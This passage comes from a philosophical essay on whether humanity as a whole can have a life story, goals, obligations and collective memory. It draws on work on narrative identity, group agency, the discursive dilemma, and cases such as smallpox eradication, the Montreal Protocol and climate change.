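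Lamarque's more serious point, in *On the Distance between Literary Narratives and Real-Life Narratives* (2007), is that events in fiction happen for the sake of a design and events in lives do not. In *Great Expectations*, a boy called Pip brings food to an escaped convict, who years later turns out to be the secret source of his fortune. They meet because the convict is hiding in the marshes near Pip's home, but also because Dickens needed him later in the plot. A reader who ignores the second explanation misses a good deal of the novel. Ana's bankruptcy has only the first kind of explanation. The bank called in her loan because it wanted its money back. If she comes to think that she went bankrupt so that she would be ready to run a cooperative, she is treating her life as if an author had planned it.

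Velleman and Kauppinen can accept all this. In Velleman's marriage example, the couple could build on their troubled years without anyone having arranged the trouble in advance. People also make plans, so some events in their lives do happen for the sake of later ones. Ana, for example, learned to keep accounts because she hoped to own a business again. She was partly the author of her life as well as its protagonist, though her plan covered only some of what happened to her and could easily have failed.

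Plans explain much less of human history. The people who first planted wild wheat wanted food, and none were trying to found a state. But describing past wars and plagues as humanity's growing pains suggests that humanity went through them in order to mature. Unless history has an author such as God, no plague happened for that purpose.

### Writing your life as a hero's journey

Strawson and his opponents disagree partly about how telling their life stories affects people, which psychologists can test. *Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life* (Rogers, Chicas and colleagues, 2023) uses a pattern that the mythologist Joseph Campbell identified in stories from many cultures. A hero sets out on a quest, overcomes obstacles with the help of friends, and comes home changed and able to help the community. The paper reduces Campbell's seventeen steps to seven elements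 (protagonist, shift, quest, allies, challenge, transformation and legacy) and introduces a questionnaire to measure how far people see them in their own lives.

In a survey of 592 Americans, people who scored higher on the questionnaire also found their lives more meaningful. The relationship was strong (a standardised coefficient of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match), but the two measures overlap. People rate whether their life "has a clear objective" on one, and whether they have goals that keep them going on the other. Someone who agrees with the first statement will usually agree with the second, whatever story they tell about their life.

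The experiments give better evidence. In one, 381 people rated how meaningful their lives were and returned the next day for a writing task. One group answered prompts about the seven elements in the order of Campbell's story, then described how they might see themselves as "a hero on an epic journey". The control group described ordinary features of their lives, such as two noticeable items in their house. Immediately afterwards, the first group rated the meaning in their lives at 5.14 on average, and the control group at 4.83. The difference is 0.22 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group will report a more meaningful life than a random person from the control group about 56% of the time. The difference on a measure of flourishing was 0.26 standard deviations.

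The researchers then tried to find out which part of the task mattered, by dividing 449 people among four versions of it.

| Writing task | Average rating of meaning in life |
|---|---|
| The seven elements in order, then oneself as a hero on a journey | 5.73 |
| Separate episodes of oneself as a hero | 5.49 |
| The seven elements in random order, with no mention of a hero | 5.46 |
| Ordinary features of one's life | 5.20 |

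The averages do not support a special role for the story, although the researchers later wrote in Scientific American that people had to both identify the elements and connect them in a coherent story, and that doing only one had a much smaller effect. Writing about oneself as a hero raised the rating by 0.29 over the control task, and writing about the elements raised it by 0.26. The full task raised it by 0.53, roughly the sum of the two. The differences between the full task and each partial version were also not statistically significant. People may have felt better for thinking about their friends and achievements, and better again for thinking of themselves as heroes.

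Another result bears more directly on Strawson's worry about distortion. After doing either the hero's journey task or the control task, 275 people looked for a hidden pattern in strings of letters such as XMXRTVTM. Half of the thirty strings they judged followed the pattern. The people who had written a hero's journey picked out an average of 12.3 strings as following the pattern, compared with 11.1 for the others, but they were no better at telling which strings did.

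Letter strings are very different from lives. Rogers and colleagues add that real-life events seldom have a "true" meaning for people to detect. Perhaps nobody can say what a divorce truly means, but Ana's bookkeeping either helped the cooperative survive or it didn't.

In the last experiment, 267 people described their most important personal problem, did a writing task, and then wrote about how they planned to deal with the problem. Those who had written a hero's journey rated their own coping 0.41 standard deviations higher. Independent coders who read the plans found no significant difference between the groups.

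All the participants were American, and nobody knows how long the effects last. The researchers did not compare the hero's journey with other kinds of story, such as tragedies. They also did not separate Diachronic from Episodic people, so the average gain is compatible with Strawson's view that self-narratives do nothing for some people and harm others.

Even if the gain is real and lasting, it is a gain in how meaningful people find their lives. Kurt Gray, one of the researchers, suggested to Nautilus that his life might be more or less meaningful depending on how he thinks about it. But the participants had the same marriages, jobs and failures behind them after the writing task as before it. On Velleman's account, a bad decade is redeemed by what comes of it later, and calling it a challenge does not change what came of it. A man who gambled away his daughter's savings could feel much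 better by describing this as an obstacle on his quest without restoring any of her money.

A hedonist would count the good feeling as a little extra pleasure and see no need for narrative value. Rosati could give it more weight, as long as the story was faithful to the events. On either view, the person who feels better is the one who benefits. If a schoolbook told human history as a hero's journey, its readers might find their own lives more meaningful, but it would not follow that history was going well for humanity.

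### A dilemma for humanity

If Strawson is right that people can live well without a self-narrative, then humanity's history can also go well without one. But his examples also weaken the case that the story matters. Strawson says he has no great concern for his future. If he died tomorrow, he would lose the good days ahead, but it is hard to see how an unfinished story would make his death any worse for him. If humanity is like him, extinction would prevent good future lives, but cutting a story short would not make it any worse.

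If MacIntyre and Schechtman are right, it matters a great deal whether a life makes sense as a story, and an early death can leave a quest incomplete. But then humanity needs a self-narrative, which on Schechtman's view must meet her two constraints. For example, someone would have to be able to explain, on humanity's behalf, why it took up farming, and the explanation would have to fit the evidence. People who make the welfare claim therefore can't both cite Strawson to excuse humanity from interpreting its history and cite MacIntyre to explain why that history matters as a story.

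Kauppinen's and Dorsey's accounts avoid this problem because they require goals and long-term projects rather than a self-narrative. Strawson's own career suggests that an Episodic person can have these. He thanks audiences at Oxford in 1999, Rutgers in 2000 and Reading in 2003 for their comments on *Against Narrativity*, which he published in 2004. He completed a project that took at least five years, whether or not he thinks of the man who spoke at Oxford as himself. If goals and projects are enough for narrative value, humanity would not need a self-narrative as long as it had aims of its own. But Rosati's objection would then apply again, because achievement may explain the value without any reference to stories.

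Strawson is also a poor model for humanity because he has a capacity for self-interpretation that humanity lacks, though he seldom uses it. He knows the facts of his past, understands what Narrative people do, and could write an autobiography. Velleman's cow could not, and Velleman's principle requires only the capacity, whether or not the subject uses it. Montaigne and Woolf had the capacity too, so their lives are evidence that people can live well without using it, but not that a story can be good for something that lacks it.

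Whether humanity has the capacity depends partly on which conditions we allow. People could perhaps set up a world assembly to discuss the human past and decide how to carry it forward. If humanity would then be using an ability it already had, humanity today is like a baby who has not yet grown up. If the assembly would instead be a new thing with its own aims, humanity is closer to the cow, which could plan for its old age only by becoming a different kind of creature.

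## When is a group an agent, and is humanity one?

On Kauppinen's and Dorsey's accounts, humanity can be the protagonist of a valuable story only if it has goals and long-term projects of its own. A group can have a joint effect without having goals. For example, a crowd leaving a stadium can flatten a flower bed without having any aims as a crowd. People often talk as if humanity has goals when they say that it defeated smallpox, saved the ozone layer and is now wrecking the climate. Billions of people played some part in these events, but that does not show that humanity has goals of its own.

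Some groups seem to have goals and judgements of their own. Ana's cooperative may plan to open a second shop, and the plan may survive after every member who proposed it has retired. The cooperative is a group agent, meaning a group that forms its own goals and judgements, acts on them and keeps them consistent. The stadium crowd is a non-agentive group, meaning a collection of agents that can bring things about together but has no goals or judgements of its own.

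### What a group needs to be an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the best-known defence of group agents in a book of 2011. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains, they set three conditions, which are each necessary and together sufficient for any agent:

- it has representations of how things are, such as beliefs
- it has motivations, such as desires or preferences
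- it can process its representations and motivations and act on them

None of these conditions requires a brain or feelings. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) describes a simple robot that sets fallen cups and bottles upright on a table. It detects where each object is and adjusts its grip to the object's size and shape, so it pursues one goal across many situations. Pettit does not count a sunflower as an agent, even though it turns reliably towards the sun, because it copes with so little variation. Group agents don't require a mysterious extra mind either. List's *Group agency and social ontology* summarises the book's view as being that group agency has individualistic foundations.

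Pettit uses a rescue to show how people can act together without forming a group agent. Strangers on a beach see a child drowning, form a human chain into the water and pull the child out. They share a goal and a plan, and they achieve something none of them could have done alone. If the child had instead been stuck on a crumbling cliff, we could guess what such helpful people might have tried, but nothing about how the group was organised determines what it would have done. A lifeboat crew, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do in unfamiliar situations, so there is often a fact about what the crew would do.

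A human group agent also needs its members to take part knowingly. Ants form something like an agent because each ant responds more or less automatically to its surroundings. Pettit thinks people cannot form one that way, since they regard what they do as their own actions. But members need not be willing. A worker who would starve without the job can still be part of a company, as long as she foresees that her work contributes to what the company does.

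### The discursive dilemma

Pettit thinks no group can rely on the obvious method of forming judgements, which is to let members vote on each question and adopt the majority's answer.

Suppose a mill sues Ana's cooperative for breaking a contract to buy flour, and three judges hear the case. The cooperative is liable if and only if the contract was valid and the cooperative broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the cooperative break its terms? | Is the cooperative liable? |
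|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (2004) call this the doctrinal paradox. Most cases do not produce it, but when one does, the outcome depends on whether the court counts votes on the separate issues or on the case as a whole. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group that follows its members' views on every question cannot be sure of being consistent.

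Changing the size of the majority does not help. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can satisfy four conditions at once, which Shussett, in *Group Agency*, an encyclopedia entry, lists by name:

- universal domain: the procedure works for any consistent views the members might hold
- collective rationality: the group's judgements are complete and consistent
- anonymity: every member's view counts equally
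- systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on what members think about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition

The case of the three judges shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it, and the same numbers are enough for every proposition. If two are enough, the court accepts that the contract was valid, that the cooperative broke its terms, and that the cooperative is not liable, which is a contradiction.

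Now suppose two judges are not enough, so the court cannot accept that the contract was valid. Since its judgements must be complete, it has to accept that the contract was invalid, although only Judge C thinks so. One judge must therefore be enough. But Judge A thinks that the contract was valid and the cooperative broke it, so the court has to accept that too, and it contradicts itself again.

The court must give up one of the conditions. It could let one judge decide everything, which abandons anonymity. More plausibly, it could vote only on validity and breach and let liability follow from the results. The cooperative would then be liable even though two of the three judges think it is not. Suppose the mill must also prove that it lost money, and each judge rejects a different requirement. Each of the three requirements then passes by two votes to one, so the court finds the cooperative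 liable although all three judges think it should win.

Pettit describes a more flexible method for groups that make decisions over months or years. Members vote on each new question and check whether the result fits their earlier decisions. If it doesn't, they identify the conflicting votes and discuss which to drop. They may drop any of them, including the latest, so the group's final view on a question will sometimes differ from the majority's. If they can't agree on what to drop, the group fails as an agent. Pettit concludes that a group that deals with such conflicts has to form a mind of its own.

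*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* disputes the last step. It presents a first empirical test of the dilemma and finds no break between what groups think and what their members think. On this view, the dilemma is about how to design institutions and does not show that groups have minds. The objection is reasonable, because we can describe the court's method without supposing that the court believes anything. But both sides agree that to make consistent decisions, a group needs some procedure for handling conflicting votes. If humanity has no such procedure, it cannot pass List and Pettit's test, and the paper's view gives no reason to credit it with a mind either.

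### Plans, commitments and rational unity

Other philosophers start from how people act together rather than from what any agent needs. Michael Bratman explains shared action through the plans of individuals. If Ana plans to clean the shop walls in the morning and a friend plans to paint them in the afternoon, their plans differ but fit together. According to Shussett, Bratman requires only that people's intentions mesh in this way, not that they match. On this account, the rescuers on the beach could share an action, but sharing it would not make them a group agent.

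Margaret Gilbert thinks that people who do something together are jointly committed to it. If two people agree to go for a walk together and one wanders off, the other is entitled to complain. Their commitment makes them what Gilbert calls a plural subject, which acts as one. Two walkers can easily make such a commitment, but it becomes harder as a group grows.

Carol Rovane has a stricter view, on which a group agent exists when its members' deliberation aims at a single, consistent point of view, which she calls rational unity. Rovane (2014) argues that this unity is always a product of effort and will, in people as well as in groups. She criticises List and Pettit for treating group agents as real while treating individual humans as agents by nature. She also thinks that when people reason from a group's point of view, they usually stop reasoning from a single point of view across their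 whole lives. Suppose the cooperative's accountant works out that the cooperative should cut her hours, then goes home and works out how to fight the decision. Rovane would say that the accountant's life contains parts of more than one agent.

Bratman's account requires plans that fit together, but when people live centuries apart, only the later ones can adjust their plans to the others'. The masons who finished Cologne Cathedral in 1880 could follow the design of those who began it in 1248, but the first masons could not adapt to their successors' decisions. Gilbert's account has the same difficulty, since nobody alive can make an agreement with the dead.

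List and Pettit's account more easily allows a group agent to last over time, because an organised group can keep its goals and procedures while its members change. A cathedral's governing body, for example, could last for centuries as one agent. But humanity would need to be organised in that way. On Rovane's account, humanity would need at least a commitment to reaching a consistent point of view, and its members would lose some of their own unity in reaching it. So even if humanity could become an agent, people might have good reasons not to want it to.

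### Does humanity have goals and judgements?

Survival seems the best candidate for a goal of humanity, since nearly everyone wants people to go on existing. But a shared desire is not enough to give a group a goal. Everyone at a bus stop wants the bus to come, and the queue still has no goal. We can test whether humanity has one in the same way that Pettit tests the beach rescuers. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will hit the Earth in ten years. We could try to predict what the American and Chinese space agencies would do, and whether their governments would cooperate. But we would be predicting the behaviour of many agents, because humanity has no procedure for choosing a plan.

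We also say that humanity knows things, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun. Usually this means that some people know them and others could look them up. People disagree about almost everything else, and we could try to settle what humanity believes by counting. Suppose a third of the world's population thinks that emissions must fall and that this requires higher fuel prices, so it supports higher prices. Another third agrees that emissions must fall but thinks this is possible without higher fuel prices, which it opposes. The last third thinks that cutting emissions would require higher fuel prices but that emissions need not fall, so it opposes higher prices too.

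Imagine a world in which everyone's beliefs are consistent, but two-thirds of people think emissions must fall, two-thirds think this requires higher fuel prices, and two-thirds oppose higher fuel prices. If humanity believed whatever most people believe, its beliefs would be contradictory, and it would be nobody's job to resolve the contradiction. The three judges, by contrast, work for a court that can change how it counts their votes.

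Scientists all over the world check one another's claims and abandon those that fail. Geologists, for example, rejected continental drift for decades and then accepted it in the 1960s. This is a good way of correcting errors about how things are, but it does not connect the findings to any decision by humanity. A climate scientist can show that a country's emissions conflict with its stated aims, but no scientific procedure then makes the country revise either.

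The United Nations General Assembly comes closer to speaking for everyone. In December 1948 it adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. But its members are states, and its resolutions generally do not bind them. It also votes on each resolution separately, so its resolutions may contradict one another. And nobody is authorized to make promises on humanity's behalf, as someone is when a company promises to pay a bill in March.

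Ord replied to this worry that no collective agent is fully coherent. That is true of companies and countries, which often pursue conflicting aims. But Pettit requires a group agent to have some way of noticing and dealing with inconsistencies, not to be perfectly consistent. Ana's cooperative has a way to do this, even if it uses it badly, and humanity doesn't.

### Smallpox, ozone and carbon dioxide

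The eradication of smallpox looks like the clearest case of humanity achieving a goal. The governing assembly of the World Health Organization adopted the aim in 1959, but progress was slow. In 1966 it approved about 2.4 million dollars a year for an intensified programme. When the programme began in 1967, an estimated 10 to 15 million people were still catching smallpox every year. At first it relied on mass vaccination, aiming to reach at least 80 per cent of the population. Its staff then found that they could stop outbreaks with less vaccine by tracing cases and vaccinating the people around them, and made this their main method. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. The assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

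WHO acted as an agent in its campaign against smallpox. It had a goal, gathered reports of cases, and changed its method when a better one appeared. It also kept to the goal when circumstances changed. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory. WHO pressed laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and by the mid-1980s only one American and one Soviet laboratory officially held any.

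But WHO is an organisation of states. It worked with national health services, which employed most of the vaccinators, and hundreds of millions of people cooperated by getting vaccinated. A mother who wanted to protect her baby may not have known of any worldwide plan. If she didn't, then on Pettit's account she was not a member of the agent that carried it out, because members must at least foresee that they are contributing to the group's performance. And Jenner, who worked in the 1790s, could hardly have been a member of an organisation founded in 1948. "Humanity eradicated smallpox" is true if it means that human beings did it, but the project belonged to WHO and its member states.

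The Montreal Protocol is a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. In 1992 the parties agreed that rich countries would stop producing and importing these CFCs by 1996, with limited exceptions. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

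The parties to the Montreal Protocol can make some decisions that individual members oppose. If they can't reach consensus on speeding up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already controls, they can approve the change by a two-thirds vote that includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The decision binds even those who voted against it. The parties can also respond to failures. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China. The parties took up the matter, the Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

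The parties to the protocol therefore come close to being a group agent with a narrow purpose. Their universal membership does not make that agent humanity, because a group of states is not the same thing as the people in them. Someone who bought a CFC-free refrigerator in 1996 may have chosen it for its price and never heard of Montreal. Governments acted for their populations as a lawyer acts for a client, and a thousand people can hire lawyers to negotiate an agreement without themselves becoming one agent.

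Nobody planned the rise in greenhouse gases. Fossil fuels and industry released about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 and about 37 billion in 2024. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to over 420. Many of the contributors were group agents, including oil companies and governments, with goals such as profit or cheap electricity. Global warming was the combined side effect of many agents pursuing their own goals.

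Most states have also agreed to stop the rise. In the Paris Agreement of 2015 they set the goal of holding warming well below 2°C, but they left each country to choose its own target. They review their progress every five years, and at the first review, in 2023, they concluded that the world was not on track. The review cannot change any country's target. The parties thus share a goal and can find out when their plans fall short of it, but they have no reliable way to correct those plans. They are a weaker agent than the parties to the Montreal Protocol, even though nearly the same states belong to both.

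### Can humanity have abilities and obligations?

In *Abilities and Obligations*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that humanity can have abilities, such as the ability to stop warming the planet, even though it is not a group agent by Rovane's test, which she uses. Similarly, if Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute, they can play a duet together even if they have never met.

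Her definition has two parts. A non-agentive group is able to produce an outcome if:

1. every member is able to do something that forms part of a pattern of behaviour across the group, and
2. the pattern would robustly produce the outcome, and not only by luck.

Members need not know about the pattern. Shoppers can standardise the price of milk while thinking only about breakfast. Some members may contribute just by not interfering. The second part of the definition excludes flukes. If fifty philosophers each threw a dart tonight, all fifty might hit the bull's eye, but the group is not able to make that happen. The definition also allows degrees of ability. The East German people were more able to bring down the Berlin Wall in 1989 than in 1969 if their joint efforts would have succeeded in a wider range of circumstances.

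Collins argues that humanity itself has abilities, not only the individual people in it, because the effect depends on how their actions combine, and different people could have produced it. If one person stopped flying and another started cutting down forests, humanity would still be able to make the Earth uninhabitable. A list of what each person can do would miss this. She denies that volcanoes would have abilities too, because people produce the group's effects through intentions and choices, and a volcano contains nobody who chooses.

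This explains well how humans could cause climate change through the choices of billions of people. But those choices belong to the individuals rather than to humanity, and none of them gives humanity a goal. The dead can no longer act, so the humanity that can stop the warming consists of people alive now and perhaps their successors. The human story also includes many earlier people, who never heard of the problem their descendants may solve.

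Collins thinks obligations are different. Her argument is short:

1. Non-agentive groups cannot make decisions.
2. Only something that can make decisions can have obligations.
3. So non-agentive groups cannot have obligations.

To defend the first premise, she considers several ways such a group might seem to decide. Suppose every human being decides to help halt climate change. That would be eight billion decisions with the same content, and each person would have the final say over only one. If people persuade one another on an internet forum, each person still makes their own decision.

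David Velleman, who also wrote about shared intention, offers a harder case. If I say I will go for a walk if you will, and you reply "Then I will", our statements together settle what both of us do. But Collins points out that a driver in traffic can decide to turn left if the car in front does. The two drivers' decisions jointly cause the turn, yet they haven't made a decision as a group. Collins grants that Velleman's walkers differ from the drivers because they make their statements publicly and in reply to each other, but she still sees a string of communications between two people rather than one decision.

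Collins supports the second premise by arguing that obligations are meant to guide action. We make demands of people because they can decide what to do in response. Suppose aliens shouted "halt climate change" at the whole world through a giant loudspeaker. No one who heard it could simply decide to do it. Collins thinks individuals do have obligations that arise from climate change, such as flying less or negotiating in good faith.

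Bill Wringe defends the opposite view in *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations* (2014). He starts with a person starving in a drought-stricken region of a failed state. Her neighbours are starving too, and no other individual can meet her needs. If she has a right to food, somebody must have an obligation to see that she gets it. Wringe concludes that the obligation falls on humanity, as the bearer of last resort.

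This argument overlooks the possibility that several rich governments could each have an obligation to contribute to a relief fund, and that their contributions together could be enough. Her right would then give rise to many obligations, none of which falls on humanity as a whole. Wringe could answer that only a shared obligation explains why each government should contribute, but her need might explain that well enough.

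Wringe's stronger argument concerns the principle that "ought implies can", which critics use to argue that only agents have obligations. In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Wringe (2018) imagines a boat that is taking on water close to land. Some passengers can swim and others cannot. If the swimmers jump out, the crew can bring the rest ashore, but no swimmer can save the boat alone, and the swimmers have no time to organise. If they all stay aboard and the others drown, they can't excuse themselves by saying they were unable to prevent it, because they could have prevented it together without being a group agent.

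The example shows that even if a group is not an agent, its members may not have the excuse of inability. But Collins agrees that non-agentive groups have abilities, so the dispute is about decisions. The boat case also differs from the climate case in a way that favours her, because if someone shouts "save the boat", each swimmer can see that they should jump. Collins's argument is mainly about groups as large as humanity, and she allows that very small groups may have joint obligations.

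Wringe's answer for large groups is that an obligation on humanity gives each person a further duty to help create organisations that can fulfil it, as far as they are able. A voter could then respond to the aliens' loudspeaker by supporting a climate treaty, so the obligation would give people some guidance. But Collins can accept that the voter has this duty and deny that it comes from a duty that humanity has. Wringe and Collins may give the voter the same advice, and it is hard to find a case that would settle who is right.

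Wringe (2025) argues in *What Can We Do?* that people can appropriately feel a kind of collective regret over a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, if they could have formed a group agent to prevent it. People might feel this regret about decades of inaction on the climate, and they can see that inaction as "our" failure without believing that humanity is an agent. Wringe himself assumes for the sake of argument that it is not, so his view would give humanity duties but no goals.

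### Would a world state make humanity an agent?

Humanity might one day become a group agent. Wringe mentions that a world state or worldwide federation could give the world's population a collective decision structure. Pettit already counts existing states as group agents, and List and Pettit's conditions set no upper limit on a group's size. A world state with a parliament, courts and a way of resolving conflicts between its laws could meet them. It could decide what to do about the asteroid, and someone would have the authority to make promises on its behalf.

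Whether humanity would then be an agent depends on who its members were. Pettit requires members to go along with the group knowingly. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, who reject contact with outsiders, would not do so, and neither would newborn babies. If the state represented them, as states represent babies now, the state would be an agent governing humanity, but it would not follow that humanity was an agent.

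The dead raise a larger problem. Collins thinks a new group agent comes into existence when people commit to thinking and acting as one. On her view, a world state founded in 2100 would begin to exist in 2100, rather than being a 200,000-year-old being that had learned to make decisions. Similarly, Ana's cooperative did not exist when its founders were at school. The state could adopt the human past as its own and teach it to children. But showing that a group can act does not settle whether it can acquire a history by remembering it in this way, or whether things can go well or badly for the group itself.

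Someone could reply, with some justification, that agency comes in degrees, so humanity could be an agent to some degree without a world state. Groups differ in the range of situations they can handle and in how well they correct their inconsistencies. The beach rescuers had almost no ability to act as a group in a new situation, the parties to the Montreal Protocol have more, and a well-run state has a great deal. Rovane's test, as Collins uses it, still sets a threshold, because it requires a group agent to be committed to rational unity, but a group can meet that test before it has achieved much unity.

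Groups can be agents to different degrees, but this does little to make humanity an agent at present. The agents that come closest to covering the whole world are bodies like the WHO, each with its own members and purposes. Humanity doesn't become an agent by containing many agents, just as a town with ten well-run companies isn't itself a company, even to a small degree.

Suppose, generously, that humanity became an agent in 1920, when the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, was founded. Humanity would then have been an agent for a little over a century, or about 0.05 per cent of the 200,000 years since the first humans. On the same scale, Ana, who lived to seventy, would have formed her first goal about two weeks before she died.

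People who think humanity is still in its infancy may accept this, since infants have no long-term goals either. But then extinction now would be more like an infant's death than like Ana's death in the middle of a project. On Kauppinen's account, a humanity with barely any goals would lose its chance of a valuable story but leave few projects of its own unfinished.

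## Does humanity remember and interpret its own past?

On Schechtman's and Rosati's accounts, a protagonist must be able to tell its own story. A group might be able to do this without being an agent. The descendants of refugees, for example, often share a strong sense of where they came from, although no organisation sets goals or makes decisions for them. Humanity might have a similar self-understanding even though it has no goals of its own.

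### How a church can have a past

In 1846 members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints fled Nauvoo, Illinois, after years of conflict with their neighbours. The first reached the Salt Lake Valley in July 1847, and about 70,000 had followed by 1869, some pulling their belongings in handcarts. Most members now live outside the United States, and many have no ancestor who made the journey. Yet a convert in Lagos can celebrate Pioneer Day every July and speak of what "we" went through on the plains.

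The philosopher David Carr tried to explain this use of "we" in *Time, Narrative, and History* (1986). According to *Narratives and the Member's Perspective* (2025), Carr thinks a community exists wherever there is an account of a "we" that lasts through its experiences and actions, and the other members accept that account. Usually one or a few members put the account into words. At Gettysburg in 1863, Abraham Lincoln said the soldiers who died there gave their lives for a project that began with the founding of the United States. Americans who accepted his account took it as their own story. Carr thinks such an account can even create a "we" where none existed.

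*Narrative and the Real World* (Carr, 2019), which also first appeared in 1986, distinguishes the practical story that makes a community what it is from a later story about it, whose interest is mainly cognitive or aesthetic. An outside historian can write an excellent book about the trek to Utah without joining the church, while a member who has lost her job may think of the trek and decide to keep going. If Carr is right, a library full of world histories would not show that humanity understands itself, because readers' interest in them might be mainly cognitive or aesthetic, like the historian's interest in the trek.

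The members of a community need not agree with their predecessors. nLab, a wiki on mathematics, applies Carr's account to mathematicians who write the story of their own research programme. It quotes his remark that other people's earlier work becomes the "background and prior condition" of one's own. This is true even if one must first undo that work.

Deborah Tollefsen and Shaun Gallagher (2017), in *We-Narratives and the Stability and Depth of Shared Agency*, argue that "we-narratives", the stories people tell about their joint projects, help to hold those projects together over time. A couple who plan to paint their kitchen at the weekend have a small we-narrative. If he goes fishing on Saturday, she can point out that this isn't what they were doing. A company's mission statement is part of a larger we-narrative. Gallagher and Tollefsen (2019), in *Advancing the 'We' Through Narrative*,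 add that we-narratives help to form a group's identity. They also think that members have to endorse the narrative and that a dominant narrative will probably face rivals.

The convert in Lagos endorsed her church's story by joining, and she can leave if she stops believing it. People don't choose to join humanity, and they can't resign from it. *Autonomous agency, we agency, and social oppression* discusses we-narratives and asks whether theories of agency overlook something important when they ignore groups that people did not choose to belong to. For humanity, they would at least overlook that membership is no evidence of accepting the story.

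The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints can reinterpret its own past. Until 1978 it barred Black men from its priesthood. In 2013 it published an essay disavowing the explanations its leaders had given, including the claim that black skin was a sign of a curse. It had archives to show what earlier leaders had said, people with the authority to correct them, and congregations that would hear of the correction.

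### How much has humanity forgotten?

Ord's figure of 2.5 per cent for the share of human history with written records assumes that humans appeared 200,000 years ago. Since 2017, fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco have provided good evidence that they appeared earlier, about 300,000 years ago. Writing began in Mesopotamia around 3200 BC, about 5,200 years ago, so written records cover 1.7 per cent of that longer history.

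The share of people who were born before writing is much smaller. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, about 9 billion of them before 8000 BC. It assumes that the population then grew from 5 million to 300 million by AD 1, with 80 births a year for every thousand people. If growth was steady, about 8 billion more people were born between 8000 and 3200 BC. About 17 billion people were therefore born before writing, or about 15 per cent of everyone ever born. The early population figures are guesses, but the share would remain small unless they were far too low.

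Humanity does not remember most of the 85 per cent of people who were born after 3200 BC. Most of them lived in places without writing or could not write themselves. As late as 1820, only about one in eight adults worldwide could read. A tax collector may have recorded how much barley a farmer owed, but he hardly ever recorded her thoughts.

People also remember without writing. Patrick Nunn and Nicholas Reid collected Aboriginal stories from 21 places around the Australian coast about the sea covering land where people used to live. They argue that these stories preserve memories of the rising seas at the end of the last ice age, more than 7,000 years ago. If they are right, some memories have lasted longer than any written record. But particular peoples handed down these memories of their own coasts, and most of humanity has never heard them.

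In *An allegory for the philosophy of history*, the philosopher Daniel Little imagines a being that lives for a thousand years but can no longer recall whole decades of its life. After turning 800, it decides to write an autobiography and collects documents, newspapers and other people's recollections. It learns that it was violent in its second century and a good father for at least a hundred years after that. In its fourth century it seized a state and made women legally subordinate to men, until they rebelled. Later it betrayed its friends. After filling eight volumes, it asks a sage how to live the rest of its life. The sage advises it, among other things, to be humble, to look for the character flaws behind what it did, and to try to make up for the harm.

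Little asks whether humanity could deal with its own past in this way, and leaves the question open. Humanity is much worse off in one respect, because its records cover so little of its past. If the 800-year-old had records for the same share of its life, they would cover only the last fourteen years. The 800-year-old can also consult witnesses, whereas nobody outside humanity recorded what happened during the Ice Age.

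However, we can discover things that nobody remembers. In 2010 geneticists showed that people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have some Neanderthal ancestors. No tradition had preserved this, but the evidence was in people's own cells. Little's being also learns most of its story from evidence, and we still think of the story as its own. So the amount humanity has forgotten doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

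The being is already one individual when it starts reading, an advantage that more records would not give humanity. Suppose it discovers that the eight volumes describe a previous owner of its palace. It could still learn from them, but it would have no reason to feel ashamed, because reading about what someone did does not make it the person who did it. The sage's advice to look for flaws of character also assumes that the being might still have whatever made it seize the state. People today who read about the Mongol conquests may learn what human beings are capable of, but none of them can ask "how could I have done those things?", because none of them was alive in the thirteenth century.

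### What do people think happened?

Even if humanity isn't one individual, its members might share an account of the past, as members of Carr's communities do. Psychologists have looked for something like a shared account by asking students about world history.

For *Representing World History in the 21st Century* (2009), Liu, Paez and colleagues surveyed about 1,580 university students in twelve countries between 2003 and 2006. The samples ranged from 60 students in Russia to 367 in Brazil. The researchers asked the students to imagine giving a seminar on world history, name the seven most important events to teach, and rate each event from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

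| Country | Event students named most often | Most-named event in their own country's history |
|---|---|---|
| China | Second World War (81%) | Founding of the People's Republic (48%) |
| India | Second World War (61%) | Independence (42%) |
| East Timor | Iraq War (56%) | Dili massacre (19%) |
| Turkey | First World War (44%) | War of Independence (42%) |
| Ukraine | Second World War (100%) | Chernobyl (69%) |

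The Second World War came first in ten of the twelve countries. War and other collective violence made up 48 per cent of the events on average, and politics another 27 per cent. On average, 72 per cent of the events came from the twentieth or twenty-first century. The oldest event in any country's top ten was the birth of Christ, which 12 per cent of the Polish students named. The invention of farming, which Ord treats as a turning point in the human story, did not appear on any of the lists, and neither did the invention of writing.

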